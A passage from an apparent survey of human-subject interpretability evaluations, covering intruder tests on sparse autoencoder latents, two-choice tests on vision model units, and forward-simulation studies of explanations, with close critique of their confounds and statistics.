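They also controlled for activation strength by sorting each latent's activating passages into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest, and taking all four in an item from the same group. Otherwise, an item could mix one passage that activates the latent strongly with three that barely do, and the strong one might look like the intruder.

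Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, seeing 10 to 20 items per latent on average. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When the passages came from the highest deciles, they found it 78% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and under 30% on one in seven. An odd-one-out test gives lower percentages than a two-choice test for the same sensitivity, so 65% here reflects higher sensitivity than 65% on a two-choice test would.

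The scores for individual latents are rough. Someone guessing on ten items gets four or more right about 12% of the time, so many of the latents that scored between 20% and 40%, which Paulo and Belrose class as slightly interpretable, might be impossible to interpret. The average over 56 latents is more reliable, but it comes from two people who designed the test, knew that the intruder's highlights were random and had long experience with the patterns latents respond to. They shuffled the latents to avoid seeing the same one many times in a row, but they still saw each one repeatedly and could have learned its pattern. People recruited online would probably do worse.

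### Does a latent mean the same thing at every strength?

When all four passages come from one decile, the test can miss a latent whose meaning changes with how strongly it activates. Suppose the snout latent responds strongly to snouts and weakly to any kind of fur. The images in the top decile would all show snouts, and those in the bottom decile would all show fur. People could find the intruder in both cases, so the latent would score well.

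Paulo and Belrose looked for such changes with a second test, in which all five passages activate the latent but one comes from a different decile. If a latent represents something that is either present or absent, such as whether a word is a month, strong and weak examples should look alike and the test should be impossible. If it represents a matter of degree, such as how angry a sentence is, distant deciles should be easy to tell apart and neighbouring ones hard. Finding one calm sentence among four furious ones should also be as easy as finding one furious sentence among four calm ones.

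Paulo and Belrose gave this test to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, rather than to people, and neither prediction held. When four passages came from the top decile and the intruder from the bottom one, Llama found the intruder 51% of the time. When the intruder came from the top decile and the other four from the bottom one, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Llama essentially never beat chance when most of the passages came from low deciles.

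The 51% rules out the idea that most latents represent one thing that is either present or absent. The 13% is harder to interpret, but one plausible explanation is that weakly activating passages have too little in common for the intruder to stand out. The strong passage may then look like the best example of whatever pattern there is, so Llama picks one of the weak ones. People showed a similar asymmetry in the memory experiments mentioned earlier, where an unfamiliar item stood out among familiar ones more than a familiar item did among unfamiliar ones. Whether people would show the same asymmetry with latents is unknown.

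### Near and distant intruders

An intruder is easier to find when it is less similar to the other items, as in the earlier example of the bus and the sleeping dog. After their experiment, Prouteau and colleagues used a language model to compute how close each intruder was in meaning to the topic's words. Students were less accurate when the intruder was closer, but the correlation was weak (−0.145), so similarity explains only about 2% of the variation between items. Adjusting the scores for similarity did not change the ranking of the models. The researchers still recommend controlling similarity in advance, because some models had received harder intruders than others by chance.

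*CRAFT* (2022), which presents a method for finding concepts in image models, deliberately used near intruders. Participants saw five crops of photographs from the same class, such as "parachute", and the intruder showed a different concept from the other four. For example, four crops might show the canopy and the fifth the cords. Machine-learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time and lay people 61%, compared with 88% in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*. The two studies used different models and different participants, so the nearer intruders are only one possible reason for the gap.

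*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) allows a closer comparison because it tests the same latents with both kinds of intruder. It studies Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, and uses Paulo and Belrose's format with 33-amino-acid stretches of protein in place of the passages. No people took the test; the judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results therefore don't directly measure human understanding, but they are still useful for designing such items.

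Claude found the intruder 34% of the time over 5,640 trials on 141 latents. It scored 15%, no better than guessing, in the 150 trials where the amino acid most often highlighted in the intruder was the same as in the other four stretches. On the other trials for the same latents, it scored 35%. Claude apparently relied on which amino acids were highlighted and learned little about their surroundings, although some latents depend on those surroundings. One latent, for example, responds to the amino acid histidine almost only where it helps to hold a zinc atom. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with matching amino acids to test whether a judge has noticed such contexts.

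People may fail to find a near intruder because the pattern is unclear to them or because the intruder is so similar to the other items that only an expert could reject it. Researchers can distinguish these cases better by using both near and distant intruders for each latent than by using either kind alone.

### Clues in the highlights

Highlights are meant to help the participant see what a latent responds to, but they can also reveal the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook centered each activating stretch of protein on its strongest activation, so the middle amino acid was highlighted in all four activating stretches. If they had highlighted random positions in the intruder, its middle amino acid would usually not have been highlighted, and a participant could have identified the intruder from the highlighting alone.

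To measure the problem, they wrote simple rules that each use one feature of the display and calculated how often the rules would find the intruder. They also tried to fix the problem by copying the intruder's highlights from a real activating stretch that was not shown.

| What determines the choice | Intruders found (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Positions of the highlights, when the intruder's are random | 80.4% |
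| Positions of the highlights, when the intruder's are copied | 20.4% |
| Number of highlights, when the intruder's are copied | 24.2% |
| Which amino acids are highlighted | 36.3% |
| Claude's judgement | 34.3% |

Copying the highlights almost eliminated the clue given by their positions. The number of highlights still gave a small clue, and Claude seems to have used it, since it was right 48% of the time when the intruder had the most unusual number and 32% of the time otherwise. A rule that only compared the highlighted amino acids did slightly better than Claude, further evidence that the test required little understanding of proteins.

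Paulo and Belrose did highlight random tokens in their intruders. They don't report whether the activating passages were centred on the strongest activation, so it's unclear whether the same shortcut was available in their test. Even without it, random highlights can make the intruder recognisable. If the highlights in four passages fall on whole words that could plausibly form a pattern, and those in the fifth fall on "of" and half of "Tuesday", the fifth is a good guess whatever the latent responds to. Some latents scored below 30%, so this can't have worked every time, but it may have raised the average.

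The intruder can also activate the latent, in which case it is not a real intruder. Jedryszek and Crook chose intruders from proteins that had supplied none of the latent's examples, but did not check that the latent was inactive in the intruders. In 329 of the 5,640 trials, it was active somewhere in the intruder. Leaving out these trials changed Claude's score by only 0.3 percentage points, but for one latent they made up 22 of the 24 trials, which makes that latent's score almost meaningless. Paulo and Belrose avoided the problem by using only passages that do not activate the latent as intruders.

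### More than one odd item

An odd-one-out item should have a single answer, but a set of words or pictures can often be grouped in more than one way. For example, an item might combine five words from a baseball topic, "pitcher", "plate", "base", "bat" and "run", with the intruder "kettle". A reader who thinks of baseball picks "kettle", but one who thinks of the kitchen groups "pitcher", "plate" and "kettle" and picks another word. Chang and colleagues found that model precision tended to be lower when the words shown had more dictionary senses, although the correlation was modest (−0.235).

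People can also pick the right item for different reasons. In one example from De Santis and colleagues' study, the intruder was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. One participant may have thought the concept was "mammals" and another "pale animals", and both would have scored a point.

Latents with two meanings raise a harder problem. Suppose a latent responds equally often to cats' faces and to cars, and an item shows four random images that activate it, plus a teapot. In half of these items, three of the four images will be of one kind and the fourth of the other. If three show cats and one shows a car, the car is as odd as the teapot, and the participant has to guess between them. Someone who gets every other item right would average 75%. With four equally common meanings, the same reasoning gives about 46%, even if the participant recognises every picture.

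Researchers who want each latent to have one meaning may consider this penalty fair. But a latent with a single vague meaning could also score 46%. An engineer could label the latent with four meanings "cats, cars, boats or clocks" and use it, but could do little with the vague one.

### Recognising a pattern without naming it

Someone can find the intruder without knowing what the other items have in common, because they only need to see that four of them look alike. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, people did well at finding intruders but agreed less about the names of concepts taken from dog breeds, because they could not agree on which animal the fragments showed.

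Paulo and Belrose think that leaving names out is an advantage. In the usual method, one language model writes a sentence describing the latent, and another uses it to predict when the latent will be active. Poor predictions may mean that the latent is hard to understand, that the sentence is badly written, or that the second model misread the sentence. The result can also change with the wording of the first model's instructions. The odd-one-out test doesn't use a sentence, so a low score is better evidence about the latent itself. The test also fits their view that people can understand a latent without having a short phrase for it.

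Paulo and Belrose's own scores support part of this argument. They found 65% of the intruders from examples alone, so people can recognise a latent's pattern without a written explanation. But they may well have thought "months" or "legal terms" before they answered, so the scores don't show that the patterns can't be put into words. Showing that would require latents that people can sort correctly but can't describe in a way that helps anyone else.

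Many uses of explanations require words. An engineer looking for the latent behind a fault can't study examples from thousands of latents, and will search a list of descriptions instead. A good intruder score doesn't guarantee that a latent's description is right. In the Boltz-1 study, 17 latents passed the test, and Claude wrote a description of each in a separate step. Jedryszek and Crook checked the descriptions against databases of known protein features. Every description named the right amino acids. Sixteen also made a checkable claim about where in a protein the latent is active, and only 11 of those claims held up. Two of the five failures rested on too few examples to be certain. In one of the clearer failures, the description said the latent responded to the amino acid proline "at structural boundaries", but it responded to nearly 87% of all the proline in the data.

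## Two-choice tests on the units of vision models

In a two-choice test, unlike an odd-one-out test, participants study reference images and then use what they learned to choose between two new ones. Borowski and colleagues applied this test to the inner units of vision models, and several of the same researchers have since used it on other models and with harder questions.

### One trial

Before the experiment, the researchers run a large set of photographs through the model and rank them by how strongly each one activates a single unit. Borowski and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They used GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, and treated its channels as the units.

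Suppose the unit responds to dog snouts. The participant sees nine photographs from the top of the ranking, probably dog portraits, and nine from the bottom, which might show fields of maize. Between them are the two queries, one from each end of the ranking. The participant decides which query belongs with the dog portraits and clicks 1, 2 or 3 next to it to show how confident they are. A green frame then marks the correct query. The next trial is about a different unit, so this feedback can teach people how to do the task but not what the snout unit responds to.

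### Photographs and synthetic images

In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people who were familiar with neural networks answered questions about 45 channels, with photographs, synthetic images or nothing as references. The queries were always photographs. People chose correctly 92% of the time with reference photographs and 82% with synthetic images, or a d′ of 1.99 and 1.29 by the two-choice formula. They were also almost four seconds faster per correct answer with photographs. Without references they scored close to 50%, so the queries alone were little help in choosing.

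The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better than synthetic images. Supporters of synthetic images argue that these isolate what a unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a snout also shows ears and grass. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the queries were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to use photographs as queries, but it doesn't show whether photographs worked better as references because they told people more about the unit or just because they were easier to compare with other photographs.

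Some channels were much harder than others. On each of two channels, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with one type of reference, but nine did with the other. A low score can therefore come from a poor explanation of a unit that people can understand.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison online with 260 people and nine of the channels. Participants scored lower than in the laboratory, but they still did better with photographs (84%) than with synthetic images (65%).

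### Covering part of a photograph

The two queries in the original test can differ in almost every way, so participants can easily choose correctly for the wrong reason. The main experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2021 removed most of these differences by making both queries from the same photograph, which strongly activated the unit. They covered part of each copy with a plain square, using a computer to find the position that reduced the activation most for one copy and least for the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly.

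For the snout unit, the first square would cover the dog's face. If the second square covers the lawn, a participant who thinks the unit responds to dogs will still choose correctly. If the second square covers the dog's body, that participant has to guess, because both squares hide part of the dog.

Fifty people took part in each of five conditions, which differed in the references they saw. The questions were about 18 units of GoogLeNet.

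| References | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% to 67% |

The references all helped about equally, but not much. If we use 60% as the uninformed baseline, the synthetic images removed only about 18% of the errors people made without them. Simple rules that ignore the references did nearly as well as the participants. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave 63% accuracy, and so did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

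Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher, so careless participants don't explain the low scores. In some questions, however, the two copies activated the unit almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. The square was also large, with sides 40% as long as the picture's, so it often couldn't cover a snout without covering most of the head.

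The position of the squares can also make this test too easy. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used the test on units in the output layer of three models, where each unit stands for a class such as "peacock" or "hot dog". In a pilot study with 42 people, those who saw no explanation were right 83% of the time. The second square had often landed on the background, so people could guess that hiding the object mattered more.

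For the main experiment, Fel and colleagues moved the second square to another object or to another part of the same object. They then compared two ways of making synthetic images. The older method, which Borowski and colleagues had also tested, gave people no significant advantage over having no explanation. The new method, MACO, keeps the mixture of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs, and it roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no explanation. The researchers might have missed this benefit with the pilot's squares, because people could already score 83% on those and had little room to improve.

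### Nine models with similar scores

The largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used the original task again to test whether people find the units of newer and larger models easier to understand. Units might be easier to understand in a large model because there could be enough of them for each feature to have its own, whereas some units in a small model have to respond to several features.

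The study compared nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks, which excluded people who missed obvious questions, rushed through or almost always clicked the same position.

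With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every model. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and people did slightly worse on two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), than on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues had decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they concluded that the models did not differ by that much. People again scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images on all seven models tested with both.

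How easy units were for people varied much more within a model than between models. The researchers found little that predicted which units would be easy. Units that respond to one small area of an image were no easier than those that respond to large areas, and rarely active units were no easier than often active ones. A unit's depth in the network clearly mattered in only two models, both trained on the 400 million images, where people did better on units in later layers.

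Each unit's score is also imprecise because it comes from 30 people's answers. A unit with a true rate of 80% could easily score 73% or 87%. The average for a model is more reliable because it combines 84 units.

Other researchers have since used the score as their standard for interpretability. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) presents an index that can be computed without human participants, and uses people's two-choice scores to check it. The justification is that nobody can define exactly what makes a unit interpretable, so researchers can instead measure whether people can interpret it. Because the score is used as a standard, it is important to know what a participant must do to score 80%.

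### When the queries are less extreme

Every score near 80% comes from queries at the extremes when photographs are ranked by how strongly they activate a unit. Zimmermann and colleagues used the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. They took the strongly activating references from roughly the 180 photographs that activated a unit most, and the strongly activating query from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating photographs in the same way from the other end of the ranking.

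The researchers then repeated the experiment on two models, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger collection. This time they chose queries closer to the middle of the ranking but kept the references at the extremes.

| Version | Position of the strongly activating query | Photographs that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just after the references | About 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | About 13,000 |
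| Hard | 95th percentile | About 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | About 192,000 |

Scores dropped sharply between the easy and medium versions and kept falling in the harder ones. With synthetic references, people were close to chance in the medium version. The researchers didn't test synthetic references in the harder versions because scores with them had been fairly low even in the easy one. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but people who had just seen nine of the strongest examples often failed to recognise it as one the unit responds to.

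A critic could call this test unfair because the references may not explain the unit's response to the queries. Suppose a unit responds very strongly to snouts and moderately to car wheels. The references would all show snouts, but a query at the 95th percentile might show a wheel, so nobody could choose correctly by understanding the references.

Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that if a unit had separate behaviours of this kind, a graph of its activations over all the photographs should have a separate small peak at the strong end. They drew the graph for 15 randomly chosen units, and each had a single peak with a smooth tail. They therefore expected the harder queries to show much the same behaviour as the references.

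This argument has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder versions tested two other models. A unit with two behaviours can also produce a single peak. Two bell curves of the same height and width merge into one peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. A unit that responds strongly to snouts and less strongly to fur could easily produce a smooth tail, because its responses to many photographs would fall in between.

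The very hard version has another problem, even if the unit has only one behaviour. If one photograph in ten shows a snout, a query at the 85th percentile of the snout unit's activations probably doesn't show one, and neither does the weakly activating query. The right answer then depends on small differences in activation between two pictures without snouts, so a participant who understood perfectly that the unit responds to snouts would still have to guess.

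Whether that makes the test unfair depends on what the researcher wants to know. An engineer who only needs to know what switches the unit on can ignore these small differences. But the rest of the network receives the unit's activation for every photograph, including the large majority without snouts. Predicting the unit's effect on the whole model requires understanding those activations too, and nine extreme examples are apparently not enough for that.

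The harder versions also changed which units looked easy. People did worse on almost every unit, and scores sometimes fell sharply even for units with high scores in the easy version. Luck accounts for some of this, since a very high score on thirty answers probably included a few lucky guesses. The researchers also mistakenly kept only 63 of the 80 units the same across the versions, but the overall fall was similar for those 63 alone.

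A list of a model's most understandable units may therefore be valid only for the queries used to produce it. One unit might score well because its strongest examples are all dog portraits, even though its moderate examples have nothing obvious in common. Another might respond to the colour orange at every level of activation. The easy version of the test could give both units the same score, although people understand much more of the second unit's behaviour.

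### Ruling out the wrong query

Choosing between two extreme queries is also easier because participants need to recognise only one of them. In interviews after the first experiments, a few participants told Borowski and colleagues that they had chosen by ruling out the wrong query. When the researchers looked through the trials, they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

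A small programming error probably made the shortcut easier. The weakly activating query always came from the 20 photographs that activated the channel least, but the strongly activating query ranked between 91st and 110th from the top, so the wrong answer was a more extreme example of its kind than the right one.

Colin and colleagues measured the effect of the shortcut with a control experiment on two of the nine models from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 for that unit. These mid-ranked photographs show almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50% if the test measured only their understanding of the unit.

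People did better on both models than the 50% expected from guessing. On ResNet-50, 62 people answered 2,480 questions and got 60.0% right (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). On ViT-B/32, 46 people answered 1,840 questions and got 53.6% right (51.3% to 55.9%).

The ResNet-50 result is hard to explain by chance. The ViT-B/32 result is less secure because the calculation treats all answers as independent, but answers about the same unit are not. If the 1,840 answers were equivalent to only about 740 independent ones, this result would no longer be statistically significant.

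Colin and colleagues attribute the extra correct answers to elimination. In their example, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, while the strongly activating ones have no easily described pattern. Elimination is the most likely explanation, since the weakly activating images were the only informative references left. Participants might also have learned from the feedback that certain kinds of photograph tend to be correct. A third group with no references would have shown how much this learning contributes. People without references scored close to chance in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, but that experiment used a different model.

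If people guessed whenever they couldn't rule out a query, they must have ruled one out on 20% of the trials for ResNet-50 and about 7% for ViT-B/32. With proper references, people scored 83% and 80% on these models. Elimination this rare can't explain most of the gap between those scores and the 50% expected by chance.

But the control may understate how often people can eliminate a query in the original test. It showed mid-ranked photographs where participants expected strongly activating ones, and some people may have chosen a query because it resembled one of these mid-ranked photographs. Leaving that side of the screen empty would have removed this distraction.

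Elimination may also explain part of the drop in scores on the harder versions. When the weakly activating query is chosen from nearer the middle of the ranking, it looks less like the weakly activating references, so participants can't rule it out as easily. Their scores would drop even if they understood what activates the unit equally well.

### Does the ranking of the two models reverse?

In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. Colin and colleagues conclude from the control experiment that this ranking reverses. When they subtract each model's uninformed baseline from its score, ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 points above.

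Subtracting the baseline from people's scores is a poor way to compare the models, because scores have less room to rise when the baseline is higher. If people scored 100% on both models, they would be 40 points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and about 46 for ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 would then seem more interpretable, even though nobody had made a mistake on either model.

Using the uninformed baseline b instead of the chance level in the guessing correction avoids this problem. The corrected score, (p − b) / (1 − b), equals 1 for any model on which people score 100%. The table compares this method with subtraction and with converting both percentages to d′ before subtracting.

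| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with strongly activating references | 83% | 80% |
| Uninformed baseline | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Score minus baseline | 23 points | 26 points |
| Share of baseline errors removed | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| Difference in d′ | 0.99 | 1.06 |

After correction for guessing, the two models are nearly tied, and ResNet-50's lead is too small to be meaningful. Uncertainty in the baselines alone means that the share of errors removed could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.59 for either model. The d′ method puts ViT-B/32 slightly ahead, but the plausible ranges overlap there too. The data therefore don't show that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50.

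The comparison also combines results from different experiments. The scores of 83% and 80% come from people whom Zimmermann and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk, and the baselines come from people whom Colin and colleagues tested a few years later. Colin and colleagues also ran the original version of the test, which would have given them scores and baselines from the same experiment, but they report results only for the altered version. Their appendix on the control shows an example screen from each version but doesn't state where they recruited the participants, how many units they tested or whether these were the same units as in the 2023 study.

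Such differences could easily change a score by more than three points. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues moved the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues from the laboratory to the internet. The task was nearly the same, but the score with photographs dropped by eight points. If the participants in the control experiment were more careful than those in the 2023 study, or saw easier units, their baselines would be too high, and subtracting them from the older scores would make the references look less helpful than they were.

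The warning behind the claimed reversal is still sound, because the two baselines differ by more than six points, twice the difference between the models' scores. A lead of two or three points in this test is therefore weak evidence of which model people understand better. Nobody has published such baselines for the other seven models. But the main conclusion of the 2023 study doesn't depend on small leads. Zimmermann and colleagues claimed that the models hardly differ, and two of them nearly tie after correction, which fits that claim.

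### Is ruling out a query a kind of understanding?

One defense of the original test is that knowing what a unit does not respond to is part of understanding it. A participant who has learned that maize activates the unit least can correctly predict some of its responses to new photographs. On this view, the extra correct answers in the control experiment are evidence of partial understanding, and researchers shouldn't subtract them.

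There is some truth in this, but the partial knowledge is of little use outside the test. "Not a corn detector" fits the snout unit, but it also fits units that respond to car wheels, faces or the colour blue. It lets people predict the unit's activation only for pictures that resemble maize. In the original test, one of the two queries always comes from the same end of the ranking as the maize, but in everyday use most photographs come from neither end.

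The value of this knowledge also depends on what the model does with low activations. Borowski and colleagues measured activations in GoogLeNet just before a step called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Maize might push the snout unit far below zero, while a doorknob leaves it only just below. After ReLU, the rest of the network receives zero for both. A participant who has learned that maize gives the lowest activation has therefore learned something that doesn't affect the model's decisions. In a model that passes negative numbers on, the same knowledge could be important, because maize would push later calculations in the opposite direction from snouts.

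A researcher who wants to count both kinds of knowledge can measure them separately. One set of trials could pair a strongly activating query with one from the middle of the ranking, to test whether participants recognise what activates the unit. Another could pair a mid-ranked query with a weakly activating one, to test whether they recognise what suppresses it. A person who knew only that the snout unit is not a corn detector would do well on the second set and score about 50% on the first. Colin and colleagues instead dropped the second query and had people point to the feature or describe it.

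## Predicting a model's decisions from its explanations

People who rely on a model usually care more about its decisions, such as which loans a bank's model will reject, than about its individual units. Forward simulation tests whether an explanation helps people predict the model's decisions.

### The design and its two main problems

Most of these experiments have two phases. In the learning phase, participants see loan applications and the model's decision on each. One group also sees explanations of the decisions, while a comparison group does not. In the test phase, both groups predict the model's decisions on new applications. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's decision, even when the model is wrong about the borrower.

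The comparison group matters because people can learn a lot from the decisions alone. If the model has rejected every applicant under 25, participants may notice this without any explanation. The comparison group's score is therefore the baseline for how well people predict without explanations.

Participants may also answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 81% of them right. Someone who always judges the reviews correctly will match the model 81% of the time without knowing anything about how it works. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) distinguishes matching the model's prediction from picking the bird's true species in an experiment with bird photographs. The two differ only when the model is wrong, so the photographs it got wrong best show whether people are predicting the model.

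The other main problem is that an explanation can reveal the decision. LIME, a popular method, approximates the model around one input with a simple weighted sum, and also displays an estimate of the model's prediction. Participants who see the LIME explanation of a test item can copy the answer. Written explanations can also reveal the answer, though less openly. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, give the example of a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The model chose "exhaustion", and its explanation was that such runners are "likely to be exhausted".

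To measure how common this is, Hase and colleagues trained a language model called T5 to predict another model's answers. T5 could identify the answer from the explanation alone, without the question, for about 85% of the human-written explanations in one collection and 97% in another. The researchers don't consider such explanations bad, so their score keeps them. It calculates how much the explanations improve the predictions separately for those that give the answer away (gain₁) and those that don't (gain₀), then averages the two:

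LAS = (gain₀ + gain₁) / 2

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations give the answer away and raise accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other ten lower it by 10 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but the adjusted gain is 10 because the adjustment gives the two groups equal weight. This also makes the score less stable. If 97% of explanations give the answer away, the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

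### Film reviews and incomes

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed an early experiment to control for both problems. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the decisions of two models. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

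The test contained equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect decisions, so a student who always knew the true answer would match the model only half the time. The explanations covered examples that were not in the test, so they did not reveal any test answers.

Hase and Bansal tested each student before and after seeing explanations, without a separate comparison group. Each student first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions.

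In a counterfactual version, students saw an input, the model's output for it and an altered copy of the input, and predicted the model's output for the copy. They answered first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The alteration changed the model's output about half the time.

The experiment compared LIME with three other types of explanation and a combination of all four. *Anchor* gives a condition under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. *Decision boundary* shows small edits that reverse the prediction, and *prototype* shows a similar example that the model uses for comparison.

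Without explanations, students predicted the text model correctly 63% of the time and the income model 71% of the time. No type of explanation reliably improved their predictions of the text model. LIME raised their accuracy on the income model by 11 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). When the researchers grouped the results by test version instead, only prototypes in the counterfactual version reliably helped, raising accuracy by about 10 points. These two results are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because they came from 20 comparisons and about one in 20 would look significant by chance.

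One of the failures shows that an explanation can be accurate but useless for a new question. The model rated this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". The altered copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. The explanation covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not help students predict the new rating.

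The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. These ratings didn't reliably indicate whether a student would predict the model's output correctly. On the text task, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Learning from heatmaps

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) criticised this design because every student did the test without explanations first and could have improved through practice. Practice may have contributed to the two improvements, but it can't explain why most of the explanations failed to help.

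In their own experiment, 1,150 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each took part in one condition. Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, except in the comparison group, heatmaps made by one of six methods. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images, and repeated the process twice with other images. The new images came without heatmaps, from which participants could have read the answers. Participants could look back at the studied images, which made the test depend less on memory. Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of each image regardless of the model, to check whether any heatmap would make people pay more attention.

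The benefit depended on the task. One model distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow. People predicted its decisions correctly 62% of the time without heatmaps, averaged over the three rounds, and 82% with the best method, Grad-CAM. For a second model, which sorted leaves into two plant families, the best method raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. None of the heatmaps helped with a third model, which distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. The irrelevant heatmaps gave no clear benefit on any of the three tasks.

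A heatmap shows which part of an image is important, but not what the model responds to there. People can easily guess the rule if the heatmap marks the snow behind a wolf, but if it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, they still have to work out whether the model uses the ears' size, shape or colour. Colin, Fel and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the marked parts of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

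The usefulness score divides people's accuracy with heatmaps by their accuracy without heatmaps. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on huskies and wolves, and the best method for leaves scored 1.13. These scores exaggerate the difference because people already did well on leaves without heatmaps. By the measure used earlier for two-choice tests, Grad-CAM removed about 54% of the errors people made without heatmaps on huskies and wolves, and the best method for leaves removed about 39%.

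The researchers also computed how faithful each method's heatmaps were to the model. These scores didn't predict which methods helped people, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. But heatmaps from different methods also differ in complexity and appearance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by making explanations wrong by known amounts. They used artificial curves and a simulated model, so they knew exactly what determined each decision. Each curve wandered at random over 200 points, with an extra peak or valley, 30 points wide, added at a random position. The curve belonged to Class A if the addition was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The random wandering produced other peaks and valleys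 of similar size, so it was hard to tell which one determined the class.

A heatmap was meant to mark the part of the curve that determined the class. For one group, it covered that part accurately, apart from some noise that made it look realistic. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part.

This design avoids both of the main problems. People had no prior knowledge that could help them classify the curves, and the heatmap could stay on the screen during the test because it showed where to look without revealing whether the feature there was a peak or a valley. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, first predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback.

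| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of ten points or more. They conclude that there is probably a threshold between 100% and 70% correctness below which additional errors make little difference.

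The flat part of this pattern is partly a floor effect. Chance level was 50%, and the group with 70% correct heatmaps scored only about four points above it, so accuracy had little room to fall further. Most people in the two lowest groups were probably guessing. If everyone had guessed on all 20 curves, the standard deviation would have been about .11, close to the .131 and .125 in the table. A threshold might exist for people who have already learned the rule, but this experiment couldn't detect it.

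The averages also don't show that people given fully correct heatmaps tended to score either high or close to chance. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 scored at least 80%, which someone guessing would do only about 0.6% of the time. With 70% or 55% correct heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the heatmap therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

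Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they can't say whether the worst heatmaps were useless or misleading. Each participant also saw heatmaps of the same correctness in both phases, so shifted heatmaps may have kept people from learning the rule or from applying it once they had learned it. Training people on correct heatmaps and testing them on shifted ones would help distinguish these possibilities.

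### Right predictions and wrong rules

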